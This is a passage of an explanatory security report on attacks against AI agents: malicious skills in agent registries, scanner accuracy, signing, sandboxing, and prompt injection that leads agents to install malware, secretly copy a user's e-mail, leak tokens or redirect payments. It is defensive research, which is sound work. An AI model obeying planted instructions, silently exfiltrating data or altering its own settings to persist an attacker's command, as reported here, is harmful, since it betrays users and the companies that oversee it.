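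One publisher made 85 of the 157 skills confirmed as malicious (54.1%), using the same template to impersonate a different brand each time. Without that publisher, the malicious share would have been 0.07%. These figures depend on whether a few busy attackers are active, so none of them is a stable background rate.

The share of malicious listings also doesn't measure how often people install them. If users mostly chose well-known skills, the risk per installation would be lower than that share, but a campaign like the Paperclip one could make the risk much higher for a few weeks.

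Liu and colleagues classify 110 of the 157 confirmed skills as data thieves, which fetch and run outside code, and 16 as agent hijackers, which override the agent's instructions. Eight combined both methods. One hijacker was an e-mail skill that made the agent copy every outgoing message to the attacker without telling the user. On the payables agent, it would have given the attacker the company's correspondence with its suppliers, which could make an invoice fraud more convincing. Across all 157 skills, the researchers found 84.2% of the harmful elements in the written instructions and 8.5% in executable code.

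### Agents that run the malware themselves

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether 18 models with access to a computer's command line would follow hostile instructions to install malware. The malware gave an attacker remote control of the machine. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

When the researchers typed the instruction directly into the conversation, 17 of the 18 models (94.4%) installed the malware. When they hid it in a document that the agent retrieved while helping an ordinary user, 15 models (83.3%) did. When another agent made the request, all 18 complied, including those that had refused in the other tests. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that the models treated other agents as trustworthy.

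These percentages count the models that an attack compromised, so they don't give the chance that a single attempt would succeed. The researchers also tried several versions of the malicious instruction, and they gave the agents only minimal security guidance to test the models' own resistance. They built the agents themselves and planted the text in a single passage of the document so that the agent was more likely to retrieve all of it. A commercial product with a policy gate or a sandbox might have stopped some of the installations.

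Newer models show a similar weakness in some settings. In He and colleagues' work, a GPT-5.5 subagent started a hostile program that the main agent had refused to run. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organization, showed that Claude Code and Codex could be tricked into running a hostile program hidden in code they were supposed to check for security problems.

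### A hostile file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 the security company Forever Security described an attack that used an ordinary text file rather than a skill or a registry. Coding agents look in a project's folder for a file of instructions from the project's developers, such as how to test the code or which style to use. Forever found such a file on a customer's computer, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). The file looked like engineering guidelines but contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the installation.

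Nobody knows how the file got there, but the researchers point out that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval. An operating system normally asks before it runs a downloaded program, but a text file doesn't trigger that prompt. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, and the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there with Codex.

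When Forever's researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it ran the malware or a harmless substitute in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used the substitute, which opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, in isolation. Codex also changed its own settings for the whole computer, so every later session, in any project, would run the attacker's command. In the terms used above, Codex both installed the malware and was a victim of it.

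The researchers then wrote a similar file for Claude Code, which they found much harder to fool. About half the time, a different attack got Claude Code to send its requests, which contained the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. With a captured token, they took over the account without running any code on the victim's computer. In about a fifth of the tests, they could also run code on the computer within the same session. The real attack targeted only Codex, so the Claude Code results show only what is possible.

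*AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the researchers see nothing for the agents' makers to patch, since the agents worked as intended when they followed the file. Attackers have abused other project files in a similar way. Google Cloud describes a settings file that a code editor reads when a user opens a project folder, which leads to the download of malicious code. Google's analysts linked it to a hacking group they were already tracking.

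## Checking, signing and confining the tools an agent installs

Suppose the payables agent asks to install the skill that the thief's e-mail recommends for opening the protected document. The company can first scan the skill for signs of harm and check who published it. After installation, it can limit what the skill's code can reach and make sure the skill doesn't change. If the skill turns out to be malicious anyway, the company has to find and remove every copy.

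### How well scanners work

A scanner examines a skill's files, usually without running them. Some scanners check the files against known malware or fixed rules. Others have a language model read the instructions and code together and judge whether the skill's actions fit its stated purpose.

Snyk's scanner combines rules with language models. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, tested its most serious checks on the 76 skills, out of 3,984, that Snyk had confirmed as malicious. Each check detected 90–100% of them, and none flagged any of 100 popular skills from skills.sh.

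Both results probably overstate the scanner's accuracy. The team found the 76 skills by reviewing what the scanner had flagged, so the test could not include a malicious skill that the scanner missed completely. A scanner that raises no false alarms on 100 skills could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the figures hold only for their hand-picked test set.

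Guo and colleagues ran a broader test of 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Snyk's scanner found 28.7% of the malicious skills. The researchers list the version they tested as using only fixed rules, which may explain part of the gap. The test set was also very different, because a language model had written 3,214 of the malicious skills by inserting attacks into ordinary ones. The researchers kept only those whose harmful behavior appeared when an agent ran them. Real attackers may not write skills like these, but the set covers methods that rarely appear in the collected campaigns.

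The choice of test set can reverse a ranking. VirusTotal found only 21.6% of all the malicious skills in the benchmark, but its score changed by up to 66 percentage points depending on the skills counted. Counting only the skills collected from real registries moved it from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. Most of those skills were near copies from two accounts, which favors a service that recognizes known malware.

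### Rare malware and false alarms

Malicious skills are rare in most registries, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Let $N$ be the number of skills, $m$ the number that are malicious, $r$ the share of malicious skills that a scanner finds (its recall) and $f$ the share of harmless skills that it flags by mistake. The share of its alarms that are correct, called precision, is

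$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,m}{r\,m + f\,(N-m)}$$

Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. A scanner with a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would find about 149 of the 157 and wrongly flag about 982 of the other 98,223, so about 13% of the skills it flagged would be malicious.

The trade-off is harder for real scanners. The next table applies five results from Guo and colleagues' benchmark to the same 98,380 skills.

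| Scanner | Recall in the benchmark | Harmless skills flagged in the benchmark | Correct alarms among 98,380 skills | False alarms among 98,380 skills | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 154 | 23,009 | 0.7% |
| Cisco, with language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 146 | 35,974 | 0.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 15.5% | 136 | 15,225 | 0.9% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% | 45 | 2,014 | 2.2% |
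| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 34 | 98 | 26% |

These are rough projections. The harmless skills in the benchmark were ClawHub's most downloaded, which probably do more than the average skill and so look more suspicious. They had also passed ClawHub's screening, which included VirusTotal, so that filtering may partly explain VirusTotal's very low false-alarm rate.

Scanners that use language models raise many false alarms because harmless skills also install programs, run commands and ask for access keys. To tell an attack from a normal step, the model must judge whether the skill's purpose justifies the step, and it can easily get this wrong. Scanners that look for exact signs of malware raise few false alarms, but they can miss a fake prerequisite because it contains few such signs.

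Precision also depends on the share of malicious skills in the registry. In Koi's first audit of ClawHub, about 12% of the skills were malicious, and at that rate the same assumed scanner would have had a precision of 93%.

A company that installs ten skills a year can use the most sensitive scanner in the table, because an employee could read the two or three skills it would wrongly flag. A registry that blocked everything the same scanner flagged would lose almost a quarter of its most popular skills.

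### A cheaper and more cautious scanner

Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé designed a scanner that a registry could run on everything. They describe it in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026). It relies on attention, a measure of how strongly a language model draws on each part of a text. An injected instruction has to attract the model's attention to work, even if ordinary instructions surround it. The scanner works in three steps:

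1. Software splits the skill into passages along its headings, paragraphs and code blocks.
2. A small model reads the whole skill, and the software ranks the passages by how much attention they received.
3. A larger model reads only the top five passages and decides whether any of them is malicious.

The researchers set the alarm threshold high enough that no harmless skill in their calibration set triggered it. They then scanned 134,934 skills from three registries and reviewed 359 flagged skills by hand. Fees for the larger model were an estimated $34 for the scan. The reviewers judged 131 of the flagged skills malicious and 27 harmless. Another 80 were security testing tools, which attack other systems but not their user. The reviewers could not agree on the remaining 121.

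The published precision of 0.83 covers only the 131 malicious and 27 harmless skills. If all the disputed skills were harmless, precision would fall to 0.47. Even then, false alarms would be about 0.1% of the skills scanned, few enough for a registry to check every alarm by hand. This caution lowers recall, and in a laboratory test the same setting found 11 of 21 skills with planted attacks.

Running several scanners doesn't give a simple answer either, because they often disagree. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills, and only one scanner raised an alarm for 81.9% of the flagged skills. The scanners look for different things. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150, while SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner for risky instructions and permissions, flagged 14. Of the 25,504 that ClawHub judged merely suspicious,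 SkillSpector flagged 75.3%. These figures can't show which scanner was right, because ClawHub's judgments came from a language model that saw the scanners' results. But a registry using only one scanner would miss most of what the others report.

### ClawHub's audits

ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal in early February 2026, after the first wave of malicious uploads. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*, reported the change on February 9. According to OpenClaw's announcement, the registry packed each skill into one file and computed its digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents do. It looked up the digest in VirusTotal's database or uploaded the file for a new scan. VirusTotal had a Gemini model read the entire skill, starting with its instructions. ClawHub automatically approved skills that the model judged benign, put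 a warning on suspicious ones, blocked downloads of malicious ones and rescanned all active skills daily. OpenClaw called the scanning "not a silver bullet" and warned that carefully written instructions could get through.

ClawHub has since changed its scanners. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes an audit that combines SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G. (AI-Infra-Guard in the table) and ClawHub's own risk analysis, and does not list VirusTotal. A.I.G. supplies evidence but cannot block a skill by itself, which makes sense given its false-alarm rate. It also can't read compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent fixes the problem.

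The audit gives a skill one of four verdicts:

- **Pass** means that the audit found nothing above low risk.
- **Review** asks users to read the findings first, although the skill may be legitimate.
- **Warn** signals a high-impact concern.
- **Malicious** tells users not to install the skill.

A separate risk level shows how much power the skill would have if it worked as intended. OpenClaw says that even a Pass is no guarantee. Warnings also become less effective if they are too common, and 25,504 skills in Koc and colleagues' sample, or 38%, were suspicious.

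### Making sure that the reviewed version is the one that runs

A scan covers only the files that exist when it runs. Constantin reported in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (2026) that the security company AIR published a harmless test skill, which passed review, and then changed the outside content it pointed to. Honest skills can also load new content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that the skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had agents fetch new instructions every few hours. Whoever controls that site could change what the agents of its 1.5 million users do, and no scan of the original skill would detect the change. A company therefore needs to ensure that its agents run the same version it reviewed.

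The simplest way to ensure this is pinning. The company records the digest of the version it reviewed, and its software won't run a version with a different digest. ClawHub's installation program offers a weaker form. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a user can pin an installed skill so that the program won't update or overwrite it. The program can also install skills listed on skills.sh. OpenClaw ties each of these to one exact version of the skill's source code and keeps the label "Not scanned by ClawHub" on it through later updates.

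Pinning a skill doesn't pin the other software it needs. Pandey, Singh and colleagues found 2,871 skills that depended on other packages in *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), and 99% of those skills didn't pin the version of at least one package. If an attacker takes over such a package, the skill can become malicious without its author changing anything. The company would have to record a digest for each package too.

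*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a certificate for the whole agent. It contains a digest $H^{cert}$ computed from a list of all the agent's skills, their versions and the digests of their code. At any later time $t$, the software computes the digest again and allows access only if

$$H(t) = H^{cert}$$

If the payables agent installed a new skill because of the thief's e-mail, the digests would no longer match and the agent would lose its access. The check is weaker for tools whose code is secret, because their digest covers only the public description, such as the name and version. The code could therefore change without changing the digest.

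### What signatures and build records prove

A digital signature links a file's digest to a publisher. Publishers traditionally signed with a secret key that they kept for years and that a thief could steal. Sigstore, a free signing service, uses short-lived keys instead:

1. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one at GitHub.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate for that account that expires quickly.
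3. The publisher's software signs the file.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where users can check it.

A signature shows which account signed the file but not what the publisher intends. The thief could open an account and sign the document-opening skill correctly. The log also doesn't show where a user got the file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) gives the example of a package uploaded to two registries with identical signatures.

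Build provenance is a signed record of how a piece of software was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used framework for such records. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a record identifies the system that built the software, the build instructions and settings, and the digests of the packages used. The record's format comes from in-toto, an older project. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) lists the parts of this format as the files concerned, the type of claim and the claim itself.

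Checking a package's build record can reveal that it was made outside the developer's normal process. If an attacker took over a developer's account and uploaded a package built on another computer, the record would be missing or would name the wrong builder. The check doesn't help if the attacker changed the source code first, because the normal process would then build the malware and document it accurately. *AI Identity* (2026) likewise notes that an agent's provenance can show how it was built but not why it acts as it does.

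Waiting before installing updates gives others time to find problems. A one-day wait would have avoided both PyPI packages in the Paperclip campaign, but even a week's wait would not have stopped its skills, which stayed online for three weeks. Waiting also delays security fixes, unless the company makes an exception for them.

For the document-opening skill, these controls establish the following:

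| Control | What the company learns | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned digest | These are the files it reviewed | The reviewer missed the malware, or the skill loads other content when it runs |
| Signature | The holder of a certain account signed these files | The account belongs to the thief, or the thief has taken it over |
| Build provenance | A certain system built the package from certain source code | The source code is malicious |
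| Delayed update | Nobody reported a problem during the wait | Nobody looked |

An independent reviewer can also sign a statement that a skill is safe. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that such an endorsement is only as good as the review behind it. Separate reviews can also miss what two approved skills can do together. A skill that reads the supplier table and a skill that sends messages could let an agent leak the table, even if each is harmless alone.

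Skill signing was still mostly a plan in mid-2026. Koc and colleagues described ClawHub's checks in June and listed signing as proposed but not implemented. In March, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) had listed a Sigstore-like system for skills as future work.

### Harmless skills with too much power

Pandey and colleagues separated whether a skill is meant to cause harm from how much of the agent's power it can use, because a scanner can easily confuse the two. Between July 28 and August 25, 2026, they scanned 6,309 skills from ClawHub and another registry, skillsmp. A language model read every file, and an agent then ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox while another model judged the results.

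They judged 338 skills (5.4%) malicious or suspicious. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly published hacking tools, so this share isn't comparable to Liu and colleagues' 0.16%. They also rated the skills' exposure, meaning how much power they had. Of the 1,621 skills rated high or critical, 1,306 appeared benign. Half of all the skills could run commands on the computer, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could read credentials.

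The researchers checked the benign verdicts by reading 140 randomly chosen skills in full. They found no missed threats, which suggests that at most about 2% of these verdicts are wrong. The malicious and suspicious verdicts are less certain, because the researchers had not finished reviewing them. Repeated scans of 89 skills gave the same verdict 84% of the time. Metano Labs, which built the scanner, employs several of the researchers, and nobody outside the company has evaluated the scanner.

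Users can't rely on a skill's declared permissions to see this power. The skill format lets an author list tools that the agent may use without asking first, but the agent can still use tools that aren't on the list. Of the 6,061 skills whose declarations the researchers could read, 770 declared anything. Only 22% of those declarations matched what the skill could do, and 59% understated it in at least one respect. The list also has no entry for access to credentials.

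Phone apps, by contrast, usually ask for more permissions than they need, because the phone blocks whatever an app hasn't requested. Skill authors gain little from listing permissions accurately, since nothing enforces the list. Pandey and colleagues suggest that an independent assessor could derive a list from the skill's files and sign it together with the exact version examined, but they haven't built this.

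### Confining the code

A sandbox can enforce limits that a declaration doesn't. The document-opening skill needs only to read one document and write its text to a file, so the company can run its code in a sandbox that contains only that document and an empty output folder, with no credentials or network access. If the code is an infostealer, it will have no passwords to steal and no way to send anything out.

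The sandbox can't guarantee that the code's output is true. The code could put the thief's account number into the text it extracts, and the payables agent would read it as part of the document. The sandbox also doesn't confine the skill's written instructions, because the agent's model reads them outside it. If the instructions tell the agent to run something else, the agent can do so with all its own permissions. The company therefore also has to confine the agent and check its actions with a policy gate.

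*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Amazon that restricts tools with tokens inside the agent's own software. Each token covers one kind of access, such as a set of folders or a list of websites, and a tool can't use the network unless it receives a network token. An agent may write new tools, but these receive only tokens that the agent already has. The system is meant to limit what the model can do even if an attacker fully controls its choices.

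L3M also supports a way of building software in which the agent that writes the code can't run it. Suppose the company has one agent write its own document opener instead of installing a stranger's:

1. **Fetch.** The building agent downloads the outside packages that the program needs. At this stage it has network access, but it can see only the public list of packages and none of the company's private files.
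2. **Build.** The same agent turns the source code into a program. It can now read the private files but has no network access, and no later stage gets it back.
3. **Run.** A different agent receives the finished program, identified by its digest. It can run the program but not change it, has no network access and can write only to a fresh output folder.

If the thief's e-mail leads the building agent to write malware, that agent has no permission to run the finished program. Another agent has to hand the program to the running agent, which can write only to the output folder. If the e-mail reaches the running agent instead, that agent can't alter the program. But some code already runs during the build, so that stage needs its own secure sandbox.

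L3M applies the same principle to files that contain build commands. An agent may edit such a file, but only a person can approve it. The approval covers the exact contents, so any later edit cancels it.

### Limiting what can leave

Some tasks need both private data and network access. The payables agent, for example, might need to look up a supplier online while it holds the supplier table. Eisenach and colleagues suggest dividing such work between two agents, one that has the private data but no network access and another that can search the web but has none of the data. The first sends the second a short question and gets back a summary.

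This division puts a limit on possible leaks. Let $S$ be the private data, $M$ the messages that the first agent sends, $E$ everything the second agent sends out and $Z$ the public information available to it. If the messages together always take up exactly $k$ bytes, then

$$I(S;E \mid Z) \le I(S;M \mid Z) \le H(M \mid Z) \le 8k \text{ bits}$$

Here $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another, and $H$ measures how much information the messages can hold. The second agent learns about the private data only from the messages, so it can't reveal more than they contain, however many websites it contacts. Messages totaling 100 bytes can leak at most 800 bits, which is enough for a few bank account numbers but not for the whole supplier table.

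The limit holds only if the agents have no other way to communicate. Even the timing or number of messages could carry information. L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on message size, and nothing forces a company to divide its agents this way or use the staged build. L3M's proofs cover individual checks in its code, but the claim that these checks together confine a malicious program rests on argument and testing.

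### Removing a skill after it has spread

Installing a skill copies it to the user's computer, and that copy remains even if the registry deletes the malicious skill from its site. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* sets out ClawHub's current rules for listings and accounts. Signed-in users can report malicious skills, impersonation or suspicious installation steps. ClawHub may hide, quarantine or revoke a listing, and may ban its publisher. If a publisher's record remains bad enough after an automatic warning, a ban can follow without further review.

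According to OpenClaw's documentation, deleting a skill with ClawHub's command-line tool hides it, and its owner or a moderator can restore it. If the owner deletes a skill, ClawHub reserves the name for 30 days.

People who installed the skill may not hear about its removal either. OpenClaw's *Security* promises public notice of flaws in ClawHub itself when users have to act, for example by replacing stolen credentials. This includes cases where a platform failure let malicious content reach users. It doesn't promise a notice each time ClawHub removes a malicious skill.

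A company therefore needs its own list of installed skills, with a digest for each, so that it can look for copies of a skill as soon as someone reports a problem with it. Standard formats already exist for listing the components of ordinary software. The list also matters for pinned skills, because pinning a malicious version keeps it in place.

Deleting the copies doesn't undo what they did. If the document-opening skill ran with access to the office computer, the company has to replace every credential stored there. It also has to search the agent's memory for planted notes, its standing instructions for orders to reinstall the skill, and the supplier table for account numbers that changed while the skill was installed.

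## How a manipulated agent alters database records

A company usually searches its supplier table for changed account numbers only if it already suspects that something is wrong, and often nobody does. When an attacker gets an agent to delete records, the programs that need them fail and employees soon notice. Theft is harder to notice because the records stay as they were, and the company may learn of it only from a log or from someone who has the data. An altered record also stays in place, but people and programs keep acting on the false information.

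A plausible alteration can go unnoticed longest because it passes every check the company makes against its own data. In the payables fraud, nothing looks wrong until the supplier asks for its money. A theft can stay hidden just as long, but while an alteration stays hidden, the company loses another payment with each invoice.

Cruder alterations are noticed quickly. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes a laboratory attack in which a support ticket led an agent, whose only job was to give each ticket a priority, to encrypt every customer's e-mail address. The agent used encryption functions that came with the database, so there was no malware for a scanner to find, and then set the ticket's priority as usual. In a real company, logins and password resets would have failed at once. That would suit an attacker who wants a ransom, but not one who is diverting payments and needs to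 go unnoticed. The attack worked on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced.

Models also seem to resist small changes less than large ones. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared planted instructions that abandon the user's task with near misses, which ask for a nearly correct result, such as a workshop announcement with the starting time moved from 10 to 11. The study tested seven models and counted a task as compromised if at least one of three attempts produced the attacker's change. On language tasks such as summarizing, near misses compromised 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points more tasks than unrelated instructions. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, was compromised on 3.2% of tasks by unrelated instructions and on 36.7% by near misses. The gap also appeared for every model in the agent tests.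 The software that wrote these attacks could see a correct answer, which a real attacker would have to guess. A supplier's bank details are easy to falsify without it, because any valid account number looks right.

### Four routes to a record

The simplest way for a manipulated agent to alter a record is to use a permitted tool with a wrong value. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. Planted text supplies a false total, so the agent uses the right tool to pay the right person the wrong amount. In *VIGIL* (2026), a user asks an agent to pay the exact amount on an invoice, and a fake system notice replaces that amount with the attacker's. A list of allowed tools would not stop either payment. The Bankrbot transfer and ScopeGate's payout test also involved a legitimate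 payment tool and an attacker's values. An employee can correct a wrong database row if someone finds it, but injection against financial agents can trigger irreversible transactions, as *SoK* (2026) notes.

Some agents write their own SQL, the language of database commands, instead of using a separate tool for each kind of change. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes an earlier study of a website chatbot that turned visitors' questions into SQL. The visitors had no database access of their own, but the chatbot's database account could reach every table and run any type of statement. A visitor could ask for other users' data in ordinary English, and the model would write the query. Standing instructions not to delete or change data did not reliably prevent it, because injected text could override them. Writing SQL directly also allows much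 larger changes than a supplier-update tool that edits one supplier at a time. A single SQL statement can change every row in a table, and only the condition the model writes into it limits which rows change.

An attacker can also leave instructions in the database for an agent to read later. Text that someone enters in a public form is stored in a table and does nothing until an agent retrieves the row. In one attack in the chatbot study, a planted record could make the chatbot tell users that there were no job postings. The user whose question triggers such an attack is honest, and the log may show only that user and the agent. False notes in an agent's memory also take effect later, and *SoK* warns that they may be hard to detect because the agent's behavior changes gradually.

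TrendAI researchers built a replica of the software that banks use to check customers' passports. The software converted an uploaded passport image to text, and an agent picked out the name, passport number and other fields and saved them in a database. Hidden text in one passport led the agent to copy other customers' details into a field of the attacker's own record, which the website then displayed to the attacker for confirmation. The agent could read every record, although the attacker had permission to see only one. TrendAI tried 200 versions of the text on 13 models, and most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some data. The company presents the test as evidence that the problem is widespread, not as a ranking of models.

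The remaining route is a connection that permits more than its owner believes. TrendAI examined a server, downloaded more than 100,000 times, that connects agents to PostgreSQL databases through the Model Context Protocol. The server was supposed to let agents read data but not change it. Its own code imposed this limit, but the database account it used could still write, and a flaw in the code let some commands through. In TrendAI's demonstration, a support ticket led an agent to read a table of access tokens and copy them into the ticket's public comments, where the attacker could collect them. The same flaw would have let an attacker alter or delete existing records.

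The security company Datadog published this flaw in August 2025, a month after the server's developers had retired the software. Docker continued to host it until early 2026, removing it after TrendAI's report in January. TrendAI argues that the flaw posed little danger before agents, because no employee would type such a command into a read-only tool by accident. A stranger, however, could get an agent to enter it. An owner who trusts the read-only label also has little reason to look for altered rows.

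### The rent payment

Banking tests for agents include a case in which an honest document and an attacker's text concern the same record. Man, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FORK*, describe a tenant who asks an agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment accordingly. The landlord has written that the rent will rise by 100 euros. Someone else has inserted a request to send the rent to a different account from now on. The bank has a scheduled payment of 1,100 euros to the landlord, so the right edit is

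$$(1{,}100,\ \text{landlord}) \rightarrow (1{,}200,\ \text{landlord})$$

and the attacker wants

$$(1{,}100,\ \text{landlord}) \rightarrow (1{,}200,\ \text{attacker})$$

Both edits use the same tool to set the same amount on the same payment, and differ only in the recipient. The payment recurs, so one wrong edit diverts the rent each time until the landlord complains.

Man and colleagues propose a rule for such cases. Only the agent's operator and the authenticated user can authorize a new action with real consequences. Documents and tool results can supply data but never authorization. Applied to the rent payment, the rule gives each person a different say over each part of the edit:

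| Part of the edit | Tenant | Landlord | Author of the inserted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to change a payment | Yes, by asking | No | No |
| Which payment to change | Yes, the rent | No | No |
| Amount | Yes | Yes, because the tenant asked the agent to follow the notice | No |
| Recipient | Yes, but the tenant requested no change | No | No |

The landlord can influence the amount only because of the tenant's request. The correct amount, 1,200 euros, appears in neither the notice nor the bank's records, so the agent has to add the 100 euros in the notice to the 1,100 in the records. A gate that accepted only values copied exactly from a document would block the correct edit.

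Software usually can't tell the landlord's sentences from the inserted one if both are in the same file, but limiting which fields the file can influence still helps. If the notice can influence only the amount, inserted text could raise the rent to 5,000 euros, but the money would still go to the landlord. An outside thief wouldn't benefit from that, though a dishonest landlord would. If the landlord really had changed banks, the tenant would have to request that change separately.

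These limits fit some definitions of privilege escalation better than others. Under Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's rule, even the correct edit is an escalation unless the landlord has permission to change the tenant's payments. Santos-Grueiro's approach requires separate authority for each value, so it can allow the new amount and refuse the new recipient. It helps the payables agent less when Maria asks it to record new bank details from the inbox, because a supplier may legitimately influence the account number and the thief poses as the supplier.

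### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Prepared statements keep a visitor's text separate from the database command. They work because the database's parser can settle the command's structure before that text arrives. A language model has no such component. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, explains that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'," a prediction based on all the text so far. Labeling outside text or training a model to discount it doesn't change how the model works. The post therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that nobody may ever fully cure prompt injection as programmers cured SQL injection. It advises developers to limit what a misled model can do, and to avoid language models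 where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

Prepared statements are still useful when an agent accesses a database, because they prevent a value supplied by the model from being executed as a command. They offer no protection when the model writes the whole statement, since the command then also comes from the model.

Prepared statements don't stop the payables fraud either, because the thief only needs to supply a value. A prepared statement that takes a supplier number and an account number will store the thief's account number like any other. Even a perfect equivalent for language models would leave this gap. CaMeL, the planning defense, comes close to such an equivalent, but a wrong ID still got past it in the smart-home test.

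### ASPIRE: searching for attacks that work

Standard attacks now rarely succeed in the banking simulations that researchers use. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, ran three automated attack methods against agents built on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and none succeeded in more than 0.7% of tests. Their own system, also called ASPIRE, succeeded in about half of its tests on AgentDojo and three quarters of those in the banking part. The older methods reword planted text for a fixed task and a fixed harmful goal, while ASPIRE searches for new combinations:

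1. It examines the agent's tools and data sources and draws a graph of the paths by which outside text could lead to a harmful action.
2. One model proposes tests of unexplored paths, and another follows up on paths that have shown promise. Each test specifies a harmful result, a method and a place for the planted text.
3. A separate step writes the planted text and an ordinary user request that will cause the agent to read it.
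4. ASPIRE runs the test. It counts a success only if fixed checks confirm the harmful result and the record of the run links it to the planted text.
5. It updates the graph and begins another round. Each run has eight rounds of up to 16 tests.

The researchers tried four attacking models against two designs of agent. One design alternates between reasoning and acting, and the other makes a plan before carrying it out. These are the shares of tests that caused the intended harm:

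| Attacking model | Banking, alternating agent | Banking, planning agent | All four AgentDojo areas, alternating agent | All four areas, planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.3% | 64.6% | 52.4% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 27.1% | 35.6% | 26.5% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.6% | 14.3% | 25.9% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.3% | 32.4% | 23.9% | 23.8% |

He, Mitra and colleagues conclude that financial tools are highly susceptible. The first row supports this, but with GPT-5.6 Luna as the attacker, banking was slightly safer than average. The simulated bank also has only ten tools, five for reading and five for acting, so an automated search can cover all of it.

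ASPIRE picks its own harmful goals, writes the user's request as well as the attack, and returns to whatever has succeeded before, so the 75.3% is not the chance that an ordinary hostile e-mail would work. It also starts with a description of the agent's tools, which an outsider may not have. Still, the result shows that near-zero success rates on fixed attacks are poor evidence of how an agent would fare against an attacker who can choose the goal. Finding each working attack on AgentDojo cost about 51 cents with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

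Some of the successful banking attacks contained no suspicious wording and presented a redirected payment as a routine notice about bank clearing, much as the payables e-mail presents the thief's account as news from a supplier. Defenses against injection lowered the success rate of the banking attacks only somewhat, from 75.3% to 51.9% when the agent's software marked outside text, to 50.8% with a trained detector, and to 64.4% with a method that reruns the task to find actions the user's request doesn't explain.

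Man and colleagues found a similar contrast by another method. Without a guardrail, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.2% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate set of scenarios, mostly adapted from AgentDojo, an attacker who had five attempts and could react to each result succeeded in 66.3% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 73.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol. That attacker could rewrite tool results and even the user's messages to the agent, which is far more power than an e-mail sender has.

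### Wrong answers from correct records

An attacker may not need to change a database row if they can make an agent misreport it. Many companies use data agents, which answer questions about a database by writing queries and analyzing the results. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six of them: four open-source systems and two commercial services from Databricks and Google. They wrote 25 attacks for each of 14 techniques, 350 in all, and ran 3,075 tests, including some with different models behind one of the systems. The attacks aimed to cause unauthorized actions, produce wrong answers or waste computing resources.

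This table gives the success rates for attacks that relied on planted content. The attack with planted SQL counted as successful if it had any unauthorized effect. The others counted as successful if the agent's answer came within 10% of the figure the attacker wanted.

| Planted content | Four open-source systems, lowest to highest | Databricks | BigQuery (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL in table cells or column comments | 0–48% | 0% | 24% |
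| False facts in comments, descriptions or notes | 0–40% | 24% | 8% |
| False content in an uploaded file that the agent adds to the data | 8–76% | 44% | Not tested |
| A document that contradicts the database | 0–100% | 80% | 84% |
| A forged policy that looks newer or more detailed | 8–68% | 80% | 88% |

Each rate is based on only 25 attacks, so differences of 10 or 20 points may be due to chance. The lowest open-source rates also make those systems look safer than they are, because one of them, DataInterpreter, often failed to connect to the database. For BigQuery, the researchers supplied the planted documents as plain text and skipped the service's own step for reading files.

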